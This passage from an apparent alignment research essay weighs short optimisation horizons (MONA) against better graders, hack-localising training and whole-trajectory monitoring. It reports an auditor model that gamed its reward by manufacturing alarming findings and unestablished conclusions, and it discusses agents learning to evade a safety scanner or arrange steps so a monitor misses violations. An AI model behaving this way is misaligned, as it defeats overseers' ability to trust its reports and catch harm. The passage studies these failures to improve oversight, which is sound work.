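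Safety training also complicates experiments on episode length, because developers deliberately use short conversations to teach models concern for the distant future. Carlsmith notes that a developer who trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. These experiments should therefore use models that have not yet had safety training, as the o3 study did.

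That example is also relevant to MONA. An overseer who rewards early steps that seem likely to lead to long-term profit may produce a model that cares about long-term profit, even though each episode is short. Carlsmith worries that such judgements are harder to get right than a reward based on real results. The overseer may see that a plan will probably make money but miss that it will also do serious harm. Training then cannot distinguish a model that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

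Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith is more hopeful about short horizons because, like Lindner, he thinks that judging an idea can be easier than having it. In his example, a user wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year, and an AI system whose only goal is immediate reward suggests one step at a time. If the user can recognise good steps, the system's best strategy is to suggest them. He grants that some tasks may be too hard to judge this way, that developers may not be able to control a model's goals, and that training directly for the long-term result may work better.

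### Better graders, better memory and whole-trajectory review

The remedies that developers report mostly keep the long horizon. One is to improve the grader. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. These intermediate outputs made a good final score easy to get.

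They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and made half of the training cases harmless so that false alarms would lower the reward. The reward still covered a whole investigation. The trained auditor, based on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and raised almost no false alarms.

A judge comparing two reports on the same town might likewise notice that only one mentions the streets that would flood. But once nearly all the agent's outlines left those streets out, the comparison would no longer reveal the omission. Shortening the horizon would remove the incentive to omit them, but that approach also requires a capable judge.

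Another remedy avoids the problem in the ransomware example, where penalties could teach the agent to evade the scanner. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and delete these after training. In their experiments, which used only small models and simple detectors, this also removed hacks that the detector had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. If the method works at scale, a developer could keep the full horizon and let the agent learn from distant results, which MONA does not allow.

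OpenAI's training on remembering instructions addresses a problem that a shorter optimisation horizon would not fix. An agent trained with MONA can also forget what the user told it a thousand steps earlier, and its overseer may have forgotten too.

Step-by-step approval could also miss a sequence like the one that got past OpenAI's scanner, if each step looked harmless. Approval also takes more work as tasks get longer. A week-long episode divided into one-hour steps requires 168 judgements, while ordinary RL can use a single score at the end.

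Crediting actions over a shorter horizon can improve performance. Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, split an agent's reward by subtask before using it in training. This raised scores by 11.5 points on simulated science experiments and 9.8 points on a grid-navigation game, where the subtasks differed most. It made no clear difference on two research and question-answering tasks. If each subtask's reward stays with the actions in that subtask, the agent also gains nothing by making the next subtask easy, though the researchers set out to improve performance, not to test this.

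Reviewing whole trajectories fits less easily with a short horizon if the monitor's verdict is used as a penalty in training. OpenAI uses its monitor to pause sessions, which works however the agent was trained. But if the agent were trained with a horizon of one step, a penalty at the end would affect only the last step, not the earlier steps that prepared the violation. With a full horizon, the penalty would reach all of those steps, but so would any reward for arranging them so that the monitor misses the violation.
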